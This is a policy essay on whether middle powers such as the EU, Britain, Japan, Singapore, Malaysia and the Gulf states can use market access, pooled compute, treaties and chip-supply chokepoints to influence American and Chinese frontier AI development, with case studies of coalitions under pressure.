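A government with a large market can also set conditions on selling there. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever their headquarters and servers are. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the 4E091 threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

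These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model. It can also require the developer to correct a problem, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act against the company's European business, so it doesn't need to own a data center or find the servers.

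These powers let the Commission keep a model off the European market, but they don't let it obtain one that the developer or its home state withholds. ENISA received Mythos 5 within six weeks of August 2, but this is weak evidence that the new powers helped, because the talks had begun in May and US restrictions had delayed them. The agency also failed to get Mythos 5.1. A model that only a few approved organizations can use may not count as being on the European market, in which case the Commission would have no sale to restrict.

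### Whether several markets together could move a developer

The Commission's leverage depends on how much a developer would lose by leaving. As an invented example, suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and keeps half of each additional dollar as profit. Three foreign markets each provide 5% of its revenue, or $1.25 billion in profit. The government of each market wants the developer to run safety tests that would cost it $2 billion a year, mainly by delaying new models.

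| Markets setting conditions | Profit at stake | Cost of complying | Developer's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One market | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | Leave |
| Three markets, each with its own tests | $3.75 billion | $6 billion | Leave all three |
| Three markets that accept the same tests | $3.75 billion | $2 billion | Comply |

The coalition gains as much from agreeing on one set of tests as from having three members. It also has to set the conditions before the developer has a strong reason to go elsewhere, and members must be willing to lose the model if the developer refuses them. That would be hard for a government whose companies already depend on the model.

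Host countries' influence also depends on the type of condition they set. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide because keeping separate versions of a product costs too much. A rule about how a developer trains or tests a model could spread this way, since developers don't want to train a frontier model twice. A rule about who may have an account is much easier to apply in one country but not another. Several countries with large markets might therefore persuade a developer to test its models more thoroughly for everyone, but have little influence over whom it serves outside their borders.

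Host countries would probably do best to ask first for something the developer has already given its own government. Anthropic promised the United States early access to important new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Extending these promises to a joint testing body in Europe, Britain and Japan would be a relatively small concession. The arrangement is practical, since the British institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch. The institute was reportedly excluded from Mythos 5.1, which shows why it would want a legal right to such access.

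None of this would help against a direct order from the home state. Losing three markets would cost the hypothetical developer $3.75 billion a year, while defying the US government could threaten the whole company. As Macron argued, foreign markets can increase the economic harm such an order would cause, but this works only if the US government cares about that harm.

### Open-weight models as the main leak

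A customer who loses access to a closed model can turn to an open-weight one, which its developer cannot withdraw. Open-weight models are therefore the main source of leakage from any coalition that tries to control access, and the amount of leakage depends on how far they lag behind the best closed models.

The 2026 estimates mostly put that lag at six to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. National Law Review, which reports both findings, adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard in July. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3's weights within days. One coding leaderboard is much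 weaker evidence than a broad evaluation, so it would be too early to conclude that the gap has closed.

With a lag of eight months, denying someone a new closed model keeps that level of ability from them for roughly eight months. If the lag stays constant, they remain eight months behind but eventually get every capability. This could seriously handicap a customer trying to compete with the best developers, but it only delays a group that wants one dangerous capability. The delay still helps if others use it well, as Project Glasswing's members try to do by fixing software flaws before attackers can find them.

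The lag also varies widely around the average, depending on the task. For the exploit in the Amazon report, Anthropic's tests suggest that a Chinese developer offered an equivalent from the start. Anthropic claims that nothing matched Mythos's strongest abilities. A coalition should therefore measure the lag for the capability it fears before deciding that a restriction is worthwhile.

Access rules may affect how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and Semafor mentions this as a risk if China had access to Mythos. Keeping such developers off closed models might slow the open-weight models that follow. But frequent shutdowns give ordinary customers a reason to switch to models that nobody can turn off. Chinese models already process about 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter,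 a service that connects users to many models. OpenRouter's users can switch unusually easily, so Chinese models' share in the wider economy may well be lower.

Hosts regain some control when people run open-weight models at scale. A company with millions of users needs data centers, and a host can make data center operators refuse to serve that company. Small users are much harder to stop. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers could run the model for a small group. Even the strict limit that MIRI proposes for unmonitored chips would allow this.

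The European Commission could order a developer to stop offering an open-weight model in Europe, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. Only a decision made before the weights are published can prevent such copies, and the Chinese government is best placed to make that decision for the leading Chinese models.

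## Building a coalition without the United States or China

When the United States cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, citizens of the other Pax Silica members lost it along with everyone else. Some people conclude from this that the middle powers, the advanced economies other than the United States and China, need their own coalition.

A coalition without the United States or China could aim to secure its own supply of AI, which no outside government could withdraw, or to control what American and Chinese developers build and whom they serve. Advocates often promise both, but a country can have a good supply of AI without having much control over AI developed elsewhere.

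### Pooling money and chips to build a frontier model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These countries have substantial talent, data and computing power, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo does not name the members, but says they would get guaranteed access to AI and become "rule-makers" in its global governance.

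Countries can save a lot of money by training a model together, because training costs the same whether ten million people use the model or a billion. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own users. Members would also share expert-labeled data, which is expensive to produce, and try to bring home researchers who work abroad.

Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, so it helps identify whom the partnership could approach but is weaker evidence of who would come.

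The memo offers CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker, as precedents, but accepts that they need a lot of adapting. As at CERN, members could contribute money, chips, data or staff according to their means and receive access in proportion, but they would have to make decisions faster than CERN does. Airbus is the closer parallel in its dependence on the United States. Its first airliner flew with engines from General Electric, an American company, so Airbus could compete with Boeing only as long as Washington let it buy them.

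The partnership would depend on American chips in the same way, as the memo acknowledges in two endnotes. If the United States stopped selling chips to the members, they could keep running the models they had, so an order like the one in June would no longer leave them without AI. But each new model they built would be further behind.

### What it would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They assume costs will keep growing at their past rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters.

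In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, mostly advises middle powers against trying. He wrote the essay days after the June order, partly as a plan and partly to show how unlikely the plan is.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centers | $275–300 billion |
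| Electricity subsidies and other payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers | $65 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centers open | $25 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to write code | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. The estimates differ so much mainly because Abecassis and colleagues price one training run and one cluster, while Leicht prices an entire company that must keep experimenting, hire away its competitors' staff and survive several elections. Leicht warns that his numbers could be far off, but he seems closer to the right order of magnitude. Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one data center complex, so the $5.7 billion that the memo projects for the leading cluster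 of 2026 would cover less than five months of that rent.

The EU plans to build five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. Together they might hold half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks the project needs. Leicht told Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion to the price.

The coalition would probably also have fewer members than the memo's language suggests. Leicht expects that the EU, Canada and Australia could start quickly. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on the United States for security and Washington could offer each a separate deal. Members would therefore have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irrevocably.

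A cheaper option is to build a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier. Leicht sees little point in this, arguing that if the United States restricts the best models, second-best ones won't protect anybody, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. That seems too strict, because a fast-follower is decent insurance against short interruptions, though not against being shut out for years while the frontier moves on. Fable was offline for 19 days, and a hospital that relied on it would have managed well in that time with a model eight months behind.

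Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes a still more modest approach, in which middle powers pool only what needs scale and keep control of how they use it. They would also buy from one another in regulated fields such as health care, transport and telecommunications, where buyers care more about reliability and jurisdiction than price.

### A bloc from the middle tier

Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) considered a quite different set of countries in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, those in the middle tier of the Biden administration's rule. He thought some of them might respond to the rule's caps on chips by forming a bloc and taking a "Third Way", whereas most observers expected them to seek promotion to the top tier or drift toward China.

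The countries would start by using their full chip allowances and perhaps pooling them across borders. Later they would use the open RISC-V standard to design simpler chips for particular industrial tasks, and build on open-weight models. The aim was a mid-tier supply of AI that Washington could not easily interrupt. If ten countries had pooled their default caps, they would have had about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Leicht's 3 million Blackwells equal about 7.5 million H100s, fifteen times as many.

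No such bloc has emerged. Harithas expected the Trump administration to keep and expand the rule, but the administration abandoned it three months after he wrote. That removed the potential members' shared grievance, and they had little else in common, since the middle tier included countries as different as Switzerland, Israel and Yemen.

The American rule of November 2026 created a smaller group with a better reason to act together. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are close to one another, and they and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips. But Malaysia's first response was to promise compliance. Even if the group organized, Harithas's plan would give it no say over foreign developers, because its members would want to rent to as many of them as possible.

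### Proposals to restrain the frontier

Other proposals are about control from the start. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft with the 16-chip limit, would put the United States and China in charge, so middle powers could do little until those two agreed.

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organizations, have drafted a plan that middle powers could start without the United States or China. They would sign a treaty against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and imports of AI services from them. If anyone pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation as the research became more dangerous. In extreme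 cases they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The two organizations hope that as the coalition grew, the United States and China would each see an advantage in joining before the other.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This protects early signatories from confronting a superpower alone, but the population threshold makes the coalition harder to assemble. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together easily pass the economic threshold but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several other large developing countries, whose governments may well care more about getting AI than about stopping it.

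The drafters concede that the plan could fail if a government believes superintelligence is close and will bring lasting dominance, because that government might accept even complete isolation for a few years.

### Leicht's objections and the replies to them

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues against the whole idea of using middle powers to influence American and Chinese AI development.

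He argues first that it doesn't work. His main example, the EU's AI Act, is unpopular, and the EU has repeatedly delayed its enforcement. If a duty under the Act became very burdensome, developers would ask the US government for help, and the Commission would probably back down. Foreign rules of this kind worked best when mid-level officials could settle them quietly, as perhaps happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He thinks that is no longer possible because AI is now a major political issue.

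Leicht also thinks attempts to build such a coalition do harm. They let American opponents of regulation dismiss AI safety as a European import, and they make governments at home suspicious of advisers who want to spend the country's limited influence on a global cause, he argues. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for its honesty about what success would take, but says it has no way out once begun and would reward any member that defected.

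He recommends that middle powers focus on defenses against misuse and on their own economies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI.

The most obvious reply is that relying on imports now looks riskier than it did in January. Leicht accepted this in June, when he wrote that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI under such a volatile administration. He still prefers trade and mutual dependence to building a rival. In a short response in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay on the $500 billion project the best on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing, because Leicht dismisses anything smaller.

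Another reply concerns rules that apply to the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether the Brussels effect will work for AI. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and do more paperwork for Europe. Iradukunda answers that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If Iradukunda is right, European rules could change American models without Washington's agreement. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so Leicht's prediction that it will back down is still untested.

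Leicht's point about national interests is probably his best, but it counts against some kinds of control more than others. A government that demands early access to a model so it can find flaws in its own hospitals' software is serving its own citizens. It would be much harder to persuade voters to accept an American embargo to stop a training run in Texas.

### What twenty jurisdictions require by law

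Schwab and colleagues tested the skeptical view by reading the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded every provision relevant to general-purpose AI in four areas, and noted where a jurisdiction had none: assessing systemic risks; evaluating models; setting prohibitions and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

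Sixteen of the twenty cover at least three areas, so they appear to agree on a lot, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction has a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find.

The prohibitions have a similar weakness. They address how people use a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so officials must usually wait for misuse before they can intervene.

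These counts come from a working paper with data up to July 30, 2026, and one strict European duty may matter more than fifty pieces of guidance. Still, they show that a coalition of these jurisdictions would start with very few laws it could enforce against a developer. Schwab and colleagues add that each country could close many of the gaps without first negotiating a treaty. If twenty parliaments passed the same evaluation requirement, they would have much of what a coalition needs. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting rules for developers that are among the most demanding in the sample.

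### Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Neighbors might find it easier to act together than countries scattered across the world. The three most relevant regions have almost opposite strengths.

| Region | Coverage | Authority | Detection | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Less than 5% of frontier compute | Binding common law on models | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Members can't easily leave, but may avoid strict enforcement |
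| Gulf states | Small now, growing fast | Strong national governments, no apparent common rule | Few large operators to watch | Depends on American chips and protection |
| Southeast Asia | Most of the compute that China rents abroad | National laws with large gaps | Poor, especially in Malaysia | Neighbors compete for the same tenants |

Of the three, only the EU has a common institution that can issue orders to developers, and access to its market gives them some reason to comply. But the AI Act sets conditions on models and does not restrict who may rent European chips. Refusing to rent those chips would also have little effect on frontier developers.

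The Gulf could become much more important. The campus planned in Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts, about as much as all the data centers in Leicht's $500 billion project, although only its first 200 megawatts are near completion. The Gulf states have a customs union, but they seem to have no common rule on who may use their compute. The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated separately with Washington, and only the UAE has joined Pax Silica. Any host that restricted American customers would also turn away the companies that supply its technology.

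In Southeast Asia, the obstacle is the companies that lease the data centers. In February 2025, Harithas cited forecasts that Malaysia would have about 3.5 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2027, up from 0.1 gigawatts in 2023, and that ByteDance, a Chinese company, would lease 628 megawatts of it, or 18%. If Malaysia refused ByteDance, Indonesia would have the land and energy to take some of the business, while Singapore has too little power to gain much.

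The regional association, ASEAN, works by consensus and rarely imposes obligations on its members. Its guide to AI governance is voluntary. But it can produce binding agreements. In 1995 its members, none of which had nuclear weapons to give up, signed a treaty that bans them from the region. A common duty to record who rents large amounts of compute would also require members to give up fairly little, so it seems a more realistic start than a common ban on Chinese tenants.

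### Dutch machines and Japanese materials

Middle powers have less compute than the United States, but they control some of what is needed to make it. Chip factories need ASML's EUV machines and specialized chemicals and other materials from Japanese companies. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use.

In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises countries to build their strategy around such bottlenecks. Countries could use these bottlenecks in three ways, which differ greatly in how much they require of Washington.

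The smallest request a coalition could make of the United States is to keep selling it chips. In Leicht's $500 billion plan, the coalition would threaten to withhold EUV machines and materials only if the United States blocked its chip purchases. Nvidia needs those machines and materials and likes having many customers, so it might argue the coalition's case in Washington.

Forethought, a research group, proposes that middle powers seek guaranteed access to American frontier models. In return, they would supply the United States with chips and data centers and support it diplomatically. If the United States withheld its models, they would turn to China, possibly selling it chips and chipmaking equipment instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centers, so that the US government could not break the deal once it had built superintelligence. Forethought advises against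 building a rival frontier model, which it thinks would be very hard.

The largest request would be that the United States stop or slow its own AI development. Leicht agrees that the suppliers have real leverage for this but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies badly enough.

The Dutch and Japanese governments currently show little sign that they would use their position against Washington. The Netherlands strongly objects to the MATCH Act, which would hurt its most valuable company, and has responded by lobbying Congress. Neither government is known to have threatened to withhold machines or materials from American companies or their suppliers.

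Practical problems also make a threat less attractive. Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, so a Dutch embargo would hit a Taiwanese company first. New machines affect production only after months of installation, and chips already in American data centers would keep working. ASML also makes important parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego, where the US government could block their export. The Dutch could cause damage faster by refusing to service machines already in use, but that would also damage Europe's chip supply.

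### A coalition with its own AI and no control

If the EU, Canada and Australia completed Leicht's project, they would have 3 million Blackwells and a model as good as any American one, which their hospitals, banks and ministries would use. If Washington then repeated its June 2026 order and barred all foreigners from the newest American models, almost nothing would change in Paris or Ottawa, because the coalition would have secured its own supply.

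A year later, an American developer begins training a model that the members consider dangerous. They ask it to stop until a joint body has run safety tests, which would cost the developer $2 billion a year, and it refuses.

The members could deny the developer their compute, but it isn't using any because their own project took over those data centers. If the developer had previously rented 5% of its compute there, it would have replaced that in about three weeks at the current growth rate. The members could also refuse it access to their model, but it has its own. If they threatened to withhold EUV machines, Washington could cut off the chips their project needs for its next model.

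The members' remaining leverage is access to their market. Suppose the developer used to make $3.75 billion a year in profit from the three members, and would have paid $2 billion for the tests to avoid losing it. But the members have encouraged their companies to use the joint model, as Leicht says they might have to, and two-thirds of the business has moved. The developer now has only $1.25 billion a year to lose, so it leaves the market and continues training.

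The project has helped the coalition in one way, because its members can now ban the American model without depriving themselves of AI, which they might not have dared to do before. The threat of a ban is most useful partway through the project, when the joint model is good enough to fall back on but most customers still buy from the American company. With these numbers, the threat stops working once about 47% of the business has moved to the joint model. Members who want to impose safety tests would have to do so before then, while they still rely on the American model.

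## Holding a coalition together when its members come under pressure

A country usually joins a coalition when membership is easy and discovers later what harm it can bring. A rival may stop buying its goods, an enemy may bomb its data centers, or the coalition's own leader may single it out for stricter treatment. There are two opposite expectations about what happens then.

On one view, pressure breaks coalitions because it makes membership more burdensome. Members would then be expected to leave, sign up with the other side as well, or stay in and quietly stop enforcing the rules. On the other view, pressure keeps members together because the protection they get from one another or from the leader becomes more valuable. They would then be expected to commit more deeply, for example through joint defenses, stricter checks or investment in each other's projects.

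Which view is right should depend on whether leaving would stop the pressure. In the earlier example of a host that needs American chips, staying in the coalition was worth $620 million a year and leaving at most $450 million. If a rival does $200 million of damage a year to members only, staying is worth $420 million, so the host leaves. If the rival would do the same damage to the host outside the coalition, both options are worth $200 million less and the host stays. If the leader also prevents half of that damage, but only for members, the gap between staying and leaving grows from $170 million to $270 million.

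When the pressure comes from the coalition's leader, a host that leaves may also lose its chips. The host can comply, comply only on paper, or refuse and hope that the leader backs down. In 1982, American allies defied US sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline, and the US lifted them later that year.

### A gas pipeline and a payments network

In December 1981, Poland's communist government imposed martial law, and President Ronald Reagan responded by banning American companies from supplying the Soviet Union with oil and gas equipment. On June 18, 1982, he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licenses. The extended ban covered turbines that Western European companies were building to General Electric designs, for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their own countries. Like BIS's current claim over Nvidia chips in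 Johor, it asserted US authority over American technology that foreign companies already had.

Britain, France, Italy and West Germany wanted their companies to honor the contracts. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several firms from obeying Washington, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. The US government retaliated by cutting off American exports to firms that broke the ban. On November 13, less than five months after extending the ban, Reagan lifted it. He cited an agreement among the allies on trade with the East, but the French government promptly denied having joined it. Gas reached Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

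The Europeans particularly resented giving up industrial contracts while American farmers sold the Soviets grain, which fits Lisa Martin's argument that a leader must accept costs of its own. Although the allies refused to enforce one rule, nobody left CoCom over the dispute, and in 1984 its members agreed on new controls for computers.

The second case, which ended the other way, involved SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. In May 2018, the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The EU stayed in and updated a law to forbid European companies from complying with the American sanctions about to return. In November, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway, citing the stability of the global financial system. American officials had warned that they could impose sanctions on SWIFT itself. Britain, France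 and Germany then created INSTEX, a separate channel for trade with Iran. It handled one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

Both times, European governments told companies to ignore Washington. In 1982 the companies mostly did, because they had factories and workers in Europe and a government order gave them legal cover. SWIFT did not, because it could not function normally without American banks and so had more to fear from Washington than from Brussels. The companies' position explains only part of the difference, since the Reagan administration also needed European help with other things, including the deployment of new missiles.

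A data center operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips resembles SWIFT much more closely, as do the lenders that paused the loan for ByteDance's chips in Malaysia. Those lenders acted on their own reading of an American rule without waiting for the Malaysian government. A supplier state can therefore get a good deal of compliance from companies that depend on it, even in a member country whose government disagrees.

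### A draft letter to 35 countries

In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), the letter tells them that they can't combine Pax Silica with China's rival framework, although it never mentions China. The letter says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

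Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining Pax Silica in June and the Chinese framework soon afterwards. It was the only country known to have joined both. It also has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, which gives the US government reason to be annoyed but also to avoid pushing too hard.

The cost hypothesis predicts double membership, but Kazakhstan is a weak example of it. No one is known to have been pressing the country when it signed. It borders both China and Russia, and neither group asked it to turn anyone away, so it gave up almost nothing by joining both. The letter would change that by attaching a disadvantage to the second membership. Kazakhstan would then have to compare what each group provides, and Pax Silica's benefits to a mineral exporter are still mostly promises of investment.

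Reuters could not determine when the State Department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft is good evidence that some officials in Washington wanted exclusive membership, but it does not yet show how countries respond to such a demand.

### Singapore after the November rule

Singapore had the most reason to complain of any member. It was a founder of Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15, 2026, the same day BIS released the rule requiring licenses for its chip imports, according to Tseng in The Epoch Times. BIS cited a higher risk of diversion but gave no country-by-country evidence for it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026).

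The rule also favors American companies in Singapore itself, since they are exempt while Singtel, the national telecommunications company, needs a license. An economist quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* said that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules because they are headquartered in different places.

Singapore's officials also felt that they had been the more willing investigators. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore began looking into Megaspeed on its own in February 2025. It later asked the US for help getting information from the server maker Supermicro, but the company provided little.

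Singapore's government barely protested in public. Its ministries promised to study the rule and said they did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, including export controls (The Business Times, *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on November 17. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". His deputy said Singapore was reviewing its regulations and monitoring.

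On December 1, Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, told reporters he was "very impressed" and wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. He offered "trustworthy entities" continued access to American technology, but Singapore's license requirement remained in place.

Wong's offer would mainly let Americans do the checking, so it supports the view that pressure deepens commitments less than it first appears to. Chen points out in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Singapore does not enforce US export controls, though it can help American investigators and could propose reforms before Washington asks. Singapore has promised more information, which would help with detection, but it has not promised to refuse Chinese customers who break no Singaporean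 law.

The cost so far also looks small. Singtel expected minimal impact, having already installed four of the six megawatts of its AI platform. On November 17, Singapore-listed data center trusts fell 0.5% to about 2%, while Singtel's shares rose, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*. Cooperating is easy for a country that loses this little, so its cooperation is weak evidence of what it would do under heavier pressure.

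### Malaysia and the UAE

Malaysia has much more to lose. Industry sources estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia was not on the June list of Pax Silica members either, so it had no membership to protect, but it still promised to comply within days.

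Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in Shenzhen that any operator willing to follow the American rules could buy the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He added that the United States, as the producer, should vet the buyers and tell Malaysia who they were. On that account, the host government has only a small role, because operators decide whether to comply and the Americans check whether they did.

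The small expected damage to the economy may explain the quick answer. In the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case, the curbs would reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy had just grown by 5.5% in a quarter. However, CIMB assumed that operations would be disrupted for only six months and that only a quarter of ongoing construction would be postponed. Permanently losing Chinese tenants could do considerably more damage.

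The outlook is worse for individual companies. YTL Power, whose group rents space to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week before the rule. Losses like these give companies a strong reason to lobby for lenient enforcement. Lenders also won't commit money to new projects until they know when the chips will arrive. One adviser to AI companies expected "delays of months", according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

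The UAE is not known to have objected to the November rule. It signed the San Francisco Declaration along with Singapore, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The UAE's ambassador to Washington had already said of the country's policy in May, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying," as The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reported.

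Washington is pressing the UAE over the ownership of its main AI company, G42. The company must become American by April 2027 or apply again for license-free chips. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export control experts had never seen anything like this condition, and the rule doesn't specify whether G42 would need an American address, parent company or shareholders. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated that they plan to make G42 an American company with mostly American owners. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to seek an extension instead.

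Selling most of G42 to Americans would be a deeper commitment than any host has made. It would also make G42 subject to American law, which would weaken the UAE as a member of any coalition that might disagree with the US government.

### Retaliation from China

China responded mildly to the San Francisco Declaration. Tseng reported that on November 16 its Foreign Ministry objected to exclusive groupings but would not say whether Xi Jinping would raise the matter with Donald Trump when they met a few days later. China is not known to have punished any country for joining Pax Silica. It may see little reason to, since the declarations don't require members to turn away Chinese customers.

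China has retaliated against several members before. In 2016, South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defense system. China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. Relations improved in October 2017 with the first THAAD battery still in place, after South Korea's foreign minister said that the government was not considering more batteries and would not join an American missile defense network.

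Australia gave up less under pressure from China. After it called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, China put tariffs of about 80% on its barley and later more than 200% on some of its wine, and informally blocked other goods. Australia did not withdraw the call, and in September 2021 it announced AUKUS, a security partnership with the United States and Britain. China removed the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024.

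Chinese retaliation led the Dutch government to back down within weeks. On September 30, 2025, the government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in its Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that production might stop. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. Within about seven months, the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica.

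None of the three left the American side, although China retaliated against them. One reason is that China objected to particular acts, which South Korea and the Netherlands could limit or suspend to ease the pressure without giving up an alliance. A compute coalition should expect similar concessions. If China retaliated against a host for evicting ByteDance, the host's easiest response would be to stay in the coalition and let ByteDance back in, perhaps under another company's name.

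These countries also had American security guarantees and, in Australia's case, other buyers for much of what China refused. Malaysia has no defense treaty with the United States, and it couldn't ship empty data centers to another customer, so it might give way sooner than South Korea did. Stanciuc notes that China used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war. China could therefore also pressure members that have no Chinese tenants.

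### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

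AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power and cooling, so that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The UAE region lost two of its three zones. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from fire suppression systems caused more damage. Several large UAE banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

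AWS advised customers to back up their data at once and consider moving to other regions (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. The whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

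Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Whether or not the claim is true, it means a host's choice of customers can affect whether an enemy regards its data centers as targets.

In April, the Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE, the first large cluster on the planned Abu Dhabi campus. La Opinión's *OpenAI en la mira de Irán* (2026) describes a video threatening "total and absolute annihilation" of installations with American capital in the region. The Guard was responding to Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants. Iran also published a list of 18 technology companies it might attack, including G42. The Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war. Iran is not known to have hit Stargate.

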